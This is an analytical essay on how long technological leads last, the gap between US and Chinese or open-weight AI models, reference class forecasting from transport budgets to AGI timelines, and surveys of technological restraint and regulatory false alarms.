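Many scholars of international relations have assumed that rising powers enjoy an "advantage of backwardness", because they can save time and money by using the leader's research. Gilli and Gilli argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* that this advantage has largely disappeared. Imperial Germany soon built a battleship comparable to Britain's *Dreadnought*. But weapons have since become so complex that imitation no longer saves much, and China has struggled to build jet fighters that rival American ones.

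One reason a lead can last is that complex machines leave little room for error. If a machine has 100 critical parts that each work 99.9 percent of the time, all of them work together 90 percent of the time. With 1,000 such parts, that falls to 37 percent. The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019) says that a 0.1 percent chance of engine failure would be unacceptable in a single-engine fighter like the F-35. It adds that China lagged in engines, aerospace software and stealth. Another reason is that much of the necessary knowledge is tacit, meaning engineers learn it by practice and can't fully write it down. War on the Rocks quotes the former US defence secretary Ashton Carter and co-authors as saying that knowledge that can't be written down "can hardly be stolen."

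The argument about complexity is plausible, but the contrast between Germany and China is weak evidence for it. Germany was already one of the world's leading industrial powers in 1906, while China was still poor when it began trying to catch up in stealth aircraft, so wealth and experience could explain much of the difference. The Soviet Union also copied the atomic bomb in four years, even though the bomb was extremely complex for its time. China has now built more J-20s than the United States built F-22s, although this doesn't show that the two aircraft are equally good. China-US Focus presents the opposing view, that China can use imitation to produce hardware faster and in larger quantities than the United States, but it also describes backwardness as an opportunity that a country can waste.

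In a response published by H-Diplo/ISSF, Gilli and Gilli also argue that Horowitz's statistics on suicide terrorism no longer support his theory once they correct problems in the research design. They accept that organisational obstacles slow the spread of other innovations, including drones.

Gilli and Gilli's argument gives more reason to expect a lasting lead in AI chips than in AI models. Making advanced chips, like making jet fighters, takes the kind of tacit knowledge and precision they describe. But a trained model is a file, and anyone who obtains its weights, the numbers it learned in training, can run an exact copy without knowing how to make one. Rivals can also train their own models on its answers, which is called distillation.

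### How far behind is the best Chinese model?

Most estimates of AI gaps are backward-looking. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares the best open-weight model, meaning one whose weights anyone can download, with the first public closed model to match its score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its level 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grows by one day each day until a better open-weight model appears.

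CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, treats models like students and benchmark tasks like exam questions of varying difficulty:

chance of solving a task = 1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

The method estimates the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit the results, then puts the abilities on a scale where every 200 points triples the odds of success. China's DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 460 points below OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 percent of the time on a task that DeepSeek's model would solve half the time.

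Other estimates of gaps in general ability and in cybersecurity appear in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* by the pseudonymous commentator scaling01 (2026), *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* by the UK's AI Security Institute (2026), and *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* by Barry for Epoch AI.

| Date | Source | Comparison | Measure | Lag in months |
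|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Epoch AI | Chinese and US models | General index, average since 2023 | 7 (range 4–14) |
| May 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and US models | Benchmarks in five fields, some not public | about 8 |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | Open and closed models | General index, average since January | 4 |
| July 2026 | scaling01 | Kimi K3 and US models | Early estimate on Epoch AI's index | 4.4–5.3 |
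| July 2026 | AISI | Open and closed models | Cybersecurity | 4–7 |
| October 2026 | Barry | GLM-5.3 and closed models | Epoch AI's cybersecurity index | 6–7 |
| December 2026 | Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro and closed models | Artificial Analysis index | 3 |

The choice of test could explain much of this range. When Kimi K3 came out in July, scaling01 found it 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on Artificial Analysis's main index, where agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58 percent of the weight. The same model was about five months behind on Epoch AI's index. Raschka used a different index from Artificial Analysis, designed for comparisons over time, but his three-month estimate may still partly reflect the choice of tests.

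Developers also choose which results to publish. DeepSeek's own tests put V4 Pro about two months behind, while CAISI, which committed to its tests before seeing the results, put it eight months behind. *How far behind are open models?* found a similar difference across 17 benchmarks, with open models 8 to 10 months behind on private tests and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. This may be because developers can train for public tests, but private tests may also cover different skills.

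According to Business Today (2026), Stanford University's AI Index called the US–China gap "effectively closed" because the best American model led by only 2.7 percent in March. But we can't convert that percentage into a lead in months without knowing how quickly scores rise. The AI Index also found that the two countries had traded the lead several times since early 2025, while Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier of its own index from 2023 to late 2025 was American.

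In cybersecurity, the developer may create part of the gap on purpose. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that Moonshot deliberately reduced K3.1 Pro's ability to write working exploits before releasing the weights. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, lagged even without such a reduction. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that K3 completed an average of 17 steps of a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, against 28.5 for the best American models. K3.1 Pro did much better despite the reduction, matching Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, released in June, on three of AISI's newer simulated networks.

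A backward-looking gap doesn't show how long the laggard will take to reach today's best model. In July, scaling01 estimated that Chinese models would match Claude Mythos Preview about 11 months after its April announcement, or about 8.6 months if Moonshot kept to its own faster trend. Epoch AI put the gap between open and closed models at four months, or eight points on its index. If open models improved by 14 points a year, as the best reasoning models have, they would need almost seven months to gain those eight points.

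### Open models, national models and hidden models

The gap between open-weight and closed models is different from the gap between countries. The best American open-weight model on 3 December, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed frontier by Raschka's method. China was about three months ahead of the United States in open models, though it trailed when closed models were included.

The two gaps can differ even for a single model. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, reports that Moonshot unveiled K3.1 Pro on 23 October, twelve days before it released the weights. The model was therefore 52 days behind Fable 5.1 when counted as a Chinese model, and 64 days behind when counted as an open-weight model. If Chinese companies stopped publishing weights, the open-weight gap would grow while China's abilities stayed the same. AISI tracks the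 open-weight gap because it helps predict when anyone will be able to run a powerful model without the developer's safeguards. The national gap matters more for rivalry between governments.

Unreleased models distort both gaps, as they do the leads between labs. For a national gap, the correction is

true lag = public lag + leader's delay before release − rival's delay before release

If Anthropic had finished Fable 5.1 100 days before releasing it, and Moonshot had finished K3.1 Pro 30 days before its release, the true lag would be 52 + 100 − 30 = 122 days, rather than the 52 days between the public releases. These delays are hypothetical, but long ones do happen. According to scaling01, Anthropic employees had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before its announcement. scaling01 also thinks that American labs spend longer on safety testing, which would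 make the public gap smaller than the true lag.

The number of copies of a model that a country can run depends on its supply of chips. Mantell and Stewart report that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. If both countries had equally good models and used the same share of their chips to run them, the United States could run about seven times as many copies. Benchmarks test one model at a time, which corresponds to demonstrating a weapon rather than deploying it, so they would show no gap between the two countries.

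American export controls are meant to preserve this advantage, but we can't tell from the current gap how well they work. Labs train models on chips they acquired months or years earlier, so a change in the rules affects scores only after a delay. Nobody can observe how far behind Chinese models would be without the controls. A small gap could mean that the controls have failed, or that Chinese labs would otherwise have caught up.

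### What a few months are worth

The current estimates of three to eight months are not unusually short for Bostrom's list, where the nearest rival was less than ten months behind in three of the six races. But as with sudden jumps, the same number of months means a larger difference in ability when progress is faster. For a metric that doubles at a steady rate,

ratio of abilities = 2^(lead / doubling time)

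Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models are about 4.4 months behind and that the length of task closed models can complete doubles every 5.5 months. The closed models can therefore complete tasks 1.74 times as long. Other leads and doubling times give these ratios:

| Lead | Doubling every year | Doubling every four months | Doubling every month |
|---|---|---|---|
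| 3 months | 1.2 times | 1.7 times | 8 times |
| 7 months | 1.5 times | 3.4 times | 128 times |
| 1 year | 2 times | 8 times | 4,096 times |

If AI research accelerated until AI's abilities doubled every month, a three-month lead would put a country as far ahead as a three-year lead in a technology that doubles every year. Short lags in past technologies are therefore poor evidence that no country could get far ahead in AI.

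A lead in AI would not necessarily give a country power over its rivals. Situational Awareness, a series of essays on advanced AI, predicts that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only to that of nuclear weapons. Yet the United States was the only nuclear power for four years and still could not stop the Soviet Union from building its own bomb. A government also has to put AI to use. By the earlier formula, a country that is three months ahead in models but takes a year longer than its rival to deploy them ends up nine months behind in use.

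A model can also be dangerous without being the best. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.3 was strong at building complete exploits without human help, about five months after Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview could do so. They work for Anthropic, which competes with open models, but Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports similar evidence. GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks on six releases before users had received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 each. Software defenders used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities during those five months, and any they hadn't fixed by the end of them became easier to attack.

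A belief that small leads matter could also make the race more dangerous. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models states that can improve their chances of winning by taking less care over safety. In this model, races are usually riskier when a small lead greatly increases the chance of winning. Better information about rivals can raise or lower the risk, because states have less reason to neglect safety if they learn they are far apart and more reason if they learn they are close.

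## Reference class forecasting, from building projects to the arrival of AI

The value of a lead in AI depends partly on when very capable systems arrive, and some forecasters have used base rates to estimate that date. This kind of forecasting has a longer record in construction. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies the planning of large projects, turned the outside view into a procedure called reference class forecasting, which the British government adopted in 2004 for roads and railways. In 2021 Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, applied similar reasoning to the arrival of AGI.

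### From 172 roads to one budget

Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, describes three steps:

1. Choose a class of past projects that is large enough for statistics but similar enough to the new project.
2. Find the distribution of their outcomes, such as how far each went over budget.
3. Place the new project in that distribution.

For British roads, the class was 172 finished projects. Planners decide how large a risk of going over budget they will accept, then look up the overrun that only that share of past projects exceeded. This percentage is the uplift:

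final budget = estimated cost × (1 + uplift)

Suppose planners estimate that a new road or railway will cost £100 million:

| Accepted risk of going over budget | Budget for a road | Budget for a railway |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | £115 million | £140 million |
| 20 percent | £132 million | £157 million |
| 10 percent | £145 million | £168 million |

A fifth of past roads went more than 32 percent over their estimates. If a new road estimated at £100 million is like the old ones, a budget of £132 million leaves a 20 percent risk of overspending.

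Flyvbjerg suggests that a funder with many projects can accept a 50 percent risk of overrun on each, because savings on some will pay for overruns on others. This advice seems slightly too optimistic. The average overrun he reports for roads is about 20 percent, which is above the 15 percent median because a few roads had very large overruns. A department that budgeted £115 million for each of a hundred roads estimated at £100 million should expect to run short by an average of about £5 million per road.

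The uplift is added to the planners' own estimate, so they can game it. A promoter who knows that officials will add 32 percent can cancel the uplift by cutting the first estimate by 24 percent. Flyvbjerg thinks many planners mislead on purpose to win funding, so he also recommends independent reviews and penalties for misleading forecasts.

In the first practical use of the uplifts, the engineering firm Ove Arup checked the plan for a tram line in Edinburgh. The promoter had added 25 percent to a base cost of £255 million, bringing the total to about £320 million. Past rail projects implied that the line needed £357 million for an even chance of staying within budget, and £400 million for an 80 percent chance. Planners can argue that their project needs a smaller uplift, but *Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's Major Roadworks Projects* (2017) warns that such adjustments may bring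 back the old bias and need strong evidence.

### What the project database shows

Flyvbjerg's data grew from 258 transport projects in 2002 to more than 16,000 projects of many kinds. His co-author Dan Gardner told Mind Tools (2023) that slightly under half of them came in on budget, and 8.5 percent came in on budget and on time. By July 2026 the database held over 22,000 projects, and these shares had hardly changed. The Project Management Institute's *What 22,000 Projects Reveal About Success and Failure* (2026) reports that 50 percent met their budgets, 8 percent met their budgets and finished on time, and 0.5 percent did both and delivered the promised benefits.

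These totals depend on the mix of projects. Flyvbjerg's *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (2022) gives averages by type for an earlier set of 2,062 projects, including these:

| Type | Actual cost ÷ estimate | Actual benefits ÷ estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Dams | 1.96 | 0.89 |
| Rail | 1.40 | 0.66 |
| Buildings | 1.36 | 0.99 |
| Bridges | 1.32 | 0.96 |
| Roads | 1.24 | 0.96 |

The set had cost figures for 1,603 projects but benefit figures for only 786. If every project had at least one of the two, 327 had both. The larger database may have a similar gap, in which case the 0.5 percent figure is based on an unusually well-documented minority of projects.

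Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2022), in *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns*, collected data on 5,392 computing projects. The median project cost what its planners had estimated, but the average project cost 1.8 times its estimate because a few went far over budget. The worst was a small software job that was budgeted at $1,500 and cost $425,000.

Among projects that cost more than twice their estimates, the overruns roughly follow a power law:

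share that cost more than *x* times the estimate = (x / 2)^(−1.3)

About 41 percent of these projects cost more than four times their estimates, and 12 percent more than ten times. If overruns followed a bell curve, overruns that large would be far rarer. The researchers suggest that a fault in one component of a computer system can force changes in many others. Their simulation shows that such chain reactions can produce a power law, though other causes might produce one too.

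With a tail this heavy, the average depends on how many disasters the sample happens to include. *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier than You Think* (Flyvbjerg and Budzier, 2011) studied 1,471 computing projects and found an average overrun of 27 percent, about a third of the later figure of 80 percent. *The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 types of project and found that only computing had a tail heavy enough to make the theoretical average infinite. If that is right, the average will never stabilize, however many projects are added. A percentile, such as the overrun that four in five projects stayed below, is a much safer basis for a budget.

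The computing data also suffer from survivorship bias. Only 29 of the 367 firms the researchers contacted took part, and the data leave out cancelled projects.

### The dispute over data and baselines

Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2018), in *Debunking fake news in a post-truth era*, attacked the original study of 258 transport projects. They called the sample unrepresentative and accused Flyvbjerg and his co-authors of cherry-picking. They also objected that Flyvbjerg measures overruns from the budget at the time officials decide to build. They prefer to use the later budget in the construction contracts.

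Suppose officials approve a railway at £100 million, sign contracts for £130 million and end up paying £143 million. The overrun is 43 percent measured from the decision to build, but only 10 percent measured from the contracts. Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues (2018) reply in *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun* that the right baseline depends on the question. Measuring from the contract budget shows how well contractors perform, while measuring from the earlier budget shows how well informed officials were when they approved the project. This is a good answer, since officials apply the uplift when they decide whether to build. The reply also points out that an earlier study by Love, which measured from the contracts, found overruns in 55 of 58 Australian projects (95 percent). Flyvbjerg found overruns in 86 percent of transport projects.

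The reply is weaker on selection. Flyvbjerg and colleagues say they included every project with valid and reliable data, and that they had admitted in 2002 that the sample was probably unrepresentative. They argue that true overruns are probably larger, because well-run projects keep better records and managers hide bad results. That is plausible, but failing projects also attract auditors and journalists, who create records that don't exist for successful projects that drew little attention. They also argue that the sample must be big enough because the results are statistically significant. Significance makes chance an unlikely explanation, but it can't rule out a biased sample. Outsiders can't easily check for bias, because many project owners share their data only if the researchers keep it confidential.

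The two sides also disagree about what causes overruns. Flyvbjerg blames optimism and deliberate deception. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui, whom Forster (2018) quotes in *Academics clash over causes of transport project cost rises*, say there is "no evidence at all" that these are the main explanations. A forecaster can use the uplifts without knowing which side is right, as long as the causes of past overruns persist.

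### A first-year chance for AGI

Nobody has a list of finished AGI projects, so a forecaster can't look up how long they usually take. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, asks what a person should believe who knows only how much effort has gone into AI since 1956, when the field began, and that it has not yet produced AGI. Davidson uses several reference classes to estimate *f*, the chance that the first year of research would succeed. Each failed year then lowers the chance for the next:

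next-year chance = 1 / (1/f + n)

Here *n* is the number of failed years. With *f* = 1/300, it is as if the forecaster had already seen 300 attempts, one of which succeeded, and each real year adds another failure. After 64 failed years, through 2020, the next-year chance is 1/364. To find the chance over several years, multiply the yearly chances of failure:

363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379 = 363/379

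The chance of AGI between 2021 and 2036 is therefore 1 − 363/379, or 4.2 percent. For any period of *k* years, the rule simplifies to

chance within k years = k / (1/f + n + k − 1)

An older rule, from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, is the same calculation with *f* = 1/2. It gives a 20 percent chance by 2036, but it would also have given a 91 percent chance of AGI within the first ten years of research. Davidson therefore looked for a more realistic *f* in four reference classes. The last column applies the rule to each value:

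| Reference class | First-year chance *f* | Chance of AGI by 2036, percent |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a scientific field is trying to build | 1/50 (optimistic) | 12 |
| | 1/300 (conservative) | 4.2 |
| | 1/3000 (lower bound) | 0.5 |
| Major technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | below 1/100 | below 8.9 |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | below 1/130 | below 7.7 |
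| Notable mathematical conjectures | 1/170 | 6.4 |

Davidson considers the first class the most informative and the mathematical conjectures the least informative, although the conjectures have the best data. Davidson settled on 1/300 by judgment and calls all the arguments for it fairly weak.

The choice of *f* matters much more than the years of failure. Sixty-four failed years lower the yearly chance only from 1/300 to 1/364, so the lack of AGI by 2020 was weak evidence that it was far off. But *f* = 1/300 is a pessimistic starting point, because it implies only an even chance of AGI by about 2255.

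The starting date is debatable, but it has little effect when *f* is small. A reader commenting on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, Epoch AI's 2022 guide to the report, calls the method useless because AGI research had no clear "first trial". Yet if the count starts in 2000, when computing power comparable to the brain's first became affordable, the chance rises only from 4.2 to 4.8 percent. The date matters more with *f* = 1/100, where the chance rises from 8.9 to 12 percent.

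### Why Davidson published 8 percent

Davidson's central estimate for AGI by 2036 was about 8 percent, roughly twice the result of the simple calculation. Counting calendar years gives 1960, when AI had few researchers, the same weight as 2020. Davidson therefore also counted each 1 percent increase in the total research done so far as one attempt.

Research effort in the United States grew by an average of 4.3 percent a year between 1930 and 2014, and Davidson assumed that AI research was growing by 11 percent. At those rates, a year of AI research contains about two and a half times as many attempts as an ordinary year of research. The 64 failed years then count as about 159 ordinary years, and the next 16 as about 40:

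40 / (300 + 159 + 39) = 8 percent

The faster growth means more failed attempts in the past as well as more attempts in the future, so the answer doubles instead of increasing by a factor of two and a half.

A third version counts each 1 percent increase in the computing power used to train the largest AI system. It gives 15 percent, partly because Davidson gives half the weight to versions that start counting only recently. Davidson gives each of the three methods a weight of 30 percent and the possibility that AGI can never be built 10 percent. The weighted average is roughly 0.3 × (4 + 8 + 15) = 8.1 percent. The full calculation also reduces the weight of methods that gave AGI a higher chance of arriving before 2020, but the result is about the same. Other inputs that Davidson finds plausible give results from 1 to 18 percent.

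### How the estimate looks in late 2026

Many forecasters now expect much earlier dates than an 8 percent chance by 2036 would suggest. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, for example, forecast 2027 for the automation of AI research, though that is a narrower ability than AGI. Spending has also risen faster than Davidson assumed. His cautious scenario had the largest training run costing $100 million by 2036, but OpenAI's Sam Altman said in 2023 that GPT-4 had already cost more than that.

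The simple rule cannot account for any of this. Six more years without AGI raise *n* to 70, so the next-year chance falls from 1/364 to 1/370, and the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 is now 10/379, or 2.6 percent. A year in which AI learned to do a day's programming work lowers the forecast as much as a year with no progress. The version based on computing power does respond to spending, but it also counts every increase that doesn't produce AGI as a failure.

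Davidson said that the method leaves out how close AI is to AGI, and offered the result as a starting point for people to update. Raising the probability of AGI by 2036 from 2.6 percent to 50 percent multiplies the odds by 37. To justify that, the progress since 2020 would have to be 37 times as likely if AGI arrives by 2036 as if it does not. That is strong evidence, but direct measurements of what AI can do could be that strong. Starting from 8 percent, a factor of about 12 would be enough.

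The base rate probably helped people in 2021 who thought AGI was too strange to deserve a probability, because even quite pessimistic inputs gave them about 1 percent. It hindered anyone who treated 8 percent as a finished forecast and gave little weight to what AI systems were learning to do. The 8 percent estimate is also almost impossible to score. Flyvbjerg can check an uplift against many later roads, but the arrival of AGI by 2036 is a single event, and an 8 percent chance is compatible with either outcome.

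### Each side picks its class

People who argue about AI often respond to one reference class by proposing another, which some forum users call "reference class tennis". Someone who expects AGI soon can compare it with goals that scientific fields set themselves and reached. Davidson lists 11 of these, which took a median of 75 years, and the same timescale would put AGI in 2031. A sceptic can reply that the list contains only successes, and that AGI belongs with technologies that transformed work and society. Davidson assumes there have been only two of those.

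Even people who agree on a class can reach different forecasts. The first class in the table supports values of *f* from 1/50 to 1/3000, so their forecasts can differ by a factor of 24.

Davidson uses several classes, weights each by its relevance and combines them. But the result depends on the method of combining them. Suppose one person favours *f* = 1/50 and another 1/3000. Averaging their forecasts for 2036, as of 2020, gives 6.5 percent, while averaging the logarithms of those forecasts gives 2.5 percent. Including several similar classes also gives extra weight to the view they share.

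The record so far can help set the weights. The chance of seeing no AGI through 2020 was 43 percent with *f* = 1/50 and 98 percent with *f* = 1/3000. If both views start with equal weight, the optimistic one should have only 31 percent of the weight after those 64 years, which lowers the combined forecast from 6.5 to 4.2 percent. Davidson used this kind of updating. It removes the arbitrary choice of which average to use, but the starting weights are still a matter of opinion, and seeing the same outcome every year can't separate the two views very well.

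Flyvbjerg chose reference classes for British transport projects by using statistical tests to find which types of project had similar risks. This let him group metros with other railways, and bridges with tunnels. The method requires many finished cases, which AGI doesn't have.

Some people would reject every reference class because they think AI is unique. Flyvbjerg's research found that managers who saw their computing projects as unique performed significantly worse than others, which is a reason for caution. NASA's leaders refused to treat even the Moon landings as unique because they believed the basic knowledge and technology already existed. The two sides disagree partly about whether that is also true of AGI, and Flyvbjerg accepts that choosing a class is harder for unfamiliar technologies.

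Choosing a reference class is easier for a narrower question. A company planning an AI data centre could compare it with buildings, which cost 36 percent more than estimated on average, or with computing projects, where extreme overruns are much more common. It could also split the budget and use a different class for each part. Within a few years, it would know how well its choice had worked.

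## Surveys of restrained technologies and of false alarms

Forecasts of when AGI will arrive usually assume that people will keep trying to build it. Those who want to slow AI down sometimes cite valuable technologies that people chose not to pursue. Their opponents cite false alarms about technology. Researchers have tried to count both, but things that nobody built and harms that never happened are hard to list.

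### Temptations that people resisted

AI Impacts, the group that searched for sudden jumps, also collects cases of restraint in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*. To qualify, a case must involve somebody who had reason to expect substantial value from a technology but held back because of harms that would not directly affect them. This rule excludes a company that drops a product for fear of lawsuits. The researchers found candidates by brainstorming, asking people and reading related work, so they chose cases because restraint had occurred.

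They have investigated three, which AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* summarises with rough estimates of the value lost:

| Technology | Who held back | Value forgone | Starting date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering (deliberately cooling the planet) | Large countries, global organisations | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | 1974 |
| Nuclear power | Some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | 1964 (US), 1987 (Italy), 2011 (Germany) |
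| Vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers | Drug companies, ethics boards | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives for COVID-19 | 1974 |

Another eleven cases look plausible to AI Impacts but remain uninvestigated, including airships, fracking and the dietary restrictions of most human cultures.

Maas, a researcher in AI governance, has collected about 160 candidate cases of technological restraint, many of which still need much more work. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), Maas defines restraint as a decision to hold off indefinitely on developing, or at least deploying, a technology. The collection also includes delays, for almost any reason. Among its cases are Japan's 250-year ban on firearms, a Soviet forerunner of the internet, and the physicist Edward Teller's plan for a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima.

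In some of these cases, nobody refused the technology. People wove cloth for five thousand years without the flying shuttle, invented in 1733, apparently because nobody had thought of it. Maas also suggests that early electric cars lost out because Americans saw petrol cars as more masculine, but poor batteries seem at least as good an explanation.

### Why Americans stopped ordering reactors

Nuclear power shows how hard it is to tell restraint from a lack of profit. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* attributes the limited use of nuclear power to public opposition and safety rules, which it says made American plants ten times as expensive to build. *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner's 2013 chapter for the European Environment Agency, puts more weight on economics.

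Nuclear power's decline began before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, from which many people date it. By September 1974, utilities had delayed 57 of 191 planned nuclear plants by a year or more. Fourteen months later they had deferred 122 and cancelled nine. Inflation had made borrowing expensive, and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than expected. Utilities also cut back on coal plants, but they cut back more on reactors because reactors cost more to build.

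This timing rules out the accident as the original cause, but not regulation, because AI Impacts dates the costly rules and the opposition from around 1970. To decide whether the case counts as restraint, a researcher would need to know what reactors would have cost without those rules, which nobody observed. Suppose nuclear electricity cost 8 cents per kilowatt-hour and coal cost 5. If reactors would have cost 4 cents under the old rules, regulation stopped a profitable technology. If they would have cost 6 cents, utilities would have chosen coal anyway.

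Restraint can also make a technology unprofitable later. Suppose each doubling of nuclear capacity cuts the cost of a plant by 20 percent. Three doublings would lower the cost to 51 percent of its starting level, while a country that stopped after one would still pay 80 percent. A historian who saw only the higher price might conclude that reactors had never been competitive.

Germany is a clearer example, because in 2011 it decided to close nuclear plants that already worked. But even there, it is uncertain who gave up how much. Much of the benefit of replacing coal is cleaner air, which a utility can't charge for. AI Impacts considers this difference between the total benefit and what anyone could have earned the biggest reason to doubt all three of its cases, since the amount earned may have been closer to $10 billion than $1 trillion. Most of the estimated value of geoengineering also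 lies in the future, so nobody has given it up yet.

### Things that nobody built

A base rate of restraint would be the share of all tempting technologies that people held back from. Neither project can calculate it, because neither has the total number of tempting technologies. If all of Maas's 160 candidates are genuine, they would be 16 percent of 1,000 tempting technologies but only 0.16 percent of 100,000.

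No archive can provide a full count of abandoned technologies, because an idea dropped after one meeting usually leaves no record. Maas argues that this makes restraint look rarer than it is, and that historians also tend to assume an abandoned technology would never have worked. That may be right, but someone looking for cases of restraint may make the opposite error and include projects that engineers dropped because they were hopeless.

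The number of possible technologies also has no limit. Grace (2022), in *Let’s think about slowing down AI*, notes that the world "barely pursues any technologies", since most imaginable machines are useless. Counting those machines as cases of restraint would push the rate of restraint towards 100 percent without showing how people respond to technologies that tempt them.

Nuclear weapons programmes come closest to having a full count of attempts, because states that start one tend to leave evidence. Maas reports that states abandoned most of the 31 to 38 programmes they undertook or considered. If each belonged to a different state, and nine states have nuclear weapons today, then 71 to 76 percent produced no weapons or ended in disarmament. But if the unit of analysis is the technology rather than the programme, nuclear weapons are a single case of a technology that states built.

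The difference matters for AI because a complete halt would require every capable developer to stop. If ten developers each had a 75 percent chance of holding back, independently of the others, the chance that all ten would hold back is only about 6 percent. A treaty or a shared norm could improve those odds by making their decisions depend on each other.

A ban may also only delay a technology. Japan eventually allowed firearms again. Scientists proposed geoengineering in 1974 and mostly avoided the subject until 2006, when the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo. Within two years, the number of papers had grown more than twentyfold. Bans still in force are censored data, like leads that haven't ended, because we know only how long they have lasted so far. The statistical methods used for leads could also estimate how long restraint lasts, but they need a starting date, and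 nobody knows when a technology became feasible if nobody tried to build it.

### Inevitable or only postponed

Grace lists valuable technologies that people have slowed for safety or ethical reasons, and argues from these cases that slowing AI would not be a radical step. For example, American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease was killing 500,000 people a year worldwide. One solid case refutes the claim that people always build what is profitable. But Grace also calls deliberate slowing "commonplace", which a hand-picked list cannot establish.

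Maas concludes only that people should be slightly more optimistic about restraint. Many abandoned technologies needed long development with an uncertain payoff and nothing to sell in the meantime, whereas AI companies can sell each new model. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) also cites undeployed technologies as a reason to think people might slow AI. Some of its examples are weak because nobody decided to resist the technology, as with the Mesoamerican civilisations that never used the wheel.

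Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy, takes the opposite view in *The future of AI is already written*. It accepts that human cloning and American nuclear power look like counterexamples, but argues that bans "only delay the inevitable". Drago replies in *Technocalvinism* that people can still steer which technologies come first. Drago also runs an AI company, so neither side is disinterested. Mechanize's claim is very hard to test without a deadline, because its supporters can describe any ban as a delay that has not ended yet.

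Old predictions would allow a fairer test, because the writers chose the technologies before anyone knew the outcome. Karpf, in *The myth of technological inevitability*, recalls that *Wired* magazine presented human cloning as the future in 1997, and nobody is known to have cloned a person since. A researcher could list every technology that *Wired* called inevitable that year and count how many arrived, though some of those that didn't arrive would have failed for technical reasons.

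*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) proposes a much narrower reference class, technologies that could raise economic output tenfold. The closest matches are the farming methods of the Neolithic and the machines of the Industrial Revolution. England tried to stop its machines from spreading abroad and failed. The paper concludes that regulation may delay AI's economic effects but probably could not keep growth at its historical rate for several decades. If AI is as valuable as its developers expect, this class suits it better than vaccine trials do. But the class contains only two episodes, and England was trying to keep machines from countries that wanted them, rather than agreeing with other countries to do without them.

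The temptation to develop AI is also growing. AI Impacts expected companies to capture the value of AI more easily than the value of reactors or geoengineering. When it wrote up its three cases, it estimated annual funding for AI at around $100 billion. Spending has since grown severalfold.

### Four false alarms among 88

Hansen and Tickner asked how often governments regulate a danger that isn't there. The European Environment Agency's earlier volume of case studies, published in 2001, covered only warnings that governments had wrongly ignored. Its editors had invited industry to submit examples of needless precaution but received none they considered suitable.

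For the later review, Hansen and Tickner searched for terms such as "over-regulation" and "health scares" and interviewed experts. They found 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm, most of them from a handful of books and articles. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) had already published a version of the analysis.

A case counted as a regulatory false positive only if it passed two tests. Regulators must have acted against a suspected risk, and later evidence must have given at least "high confidence", meaning 67 percent or more, that the risk did not exist. Hansen and Tickner relied on international scientific reviews where they could, then on national ones, then on journal articles. Their full list gives these totals:

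| Category | Test | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real risk | A hazard exists and people or nature are exposed to it | Acid rain | 28 |
| "The jury is still out" | The hazard or exposure is uncertain, or experts dispute it | Mobile phones | 32 |
| Unregulated alarm | Somebody raised an alarm but regulators did not act | MMR vaccine and autism | 11 |
| Too narrow a definition of risk | Critics dismissed one danger and overlooked another | Hair dyes | 7 |
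| Risk-risk trade-off | Acting against one risk creates another | Nitrites in meat | 6 |
| False positive | Regulators acted and the risk was not real | Saccharin | 4 |

The other three false positives were a vaccination campaign against swine flu in 1976, restrictions on irradiated food, and a decision to plant extra corn in 1971 in case a crop disease returned.

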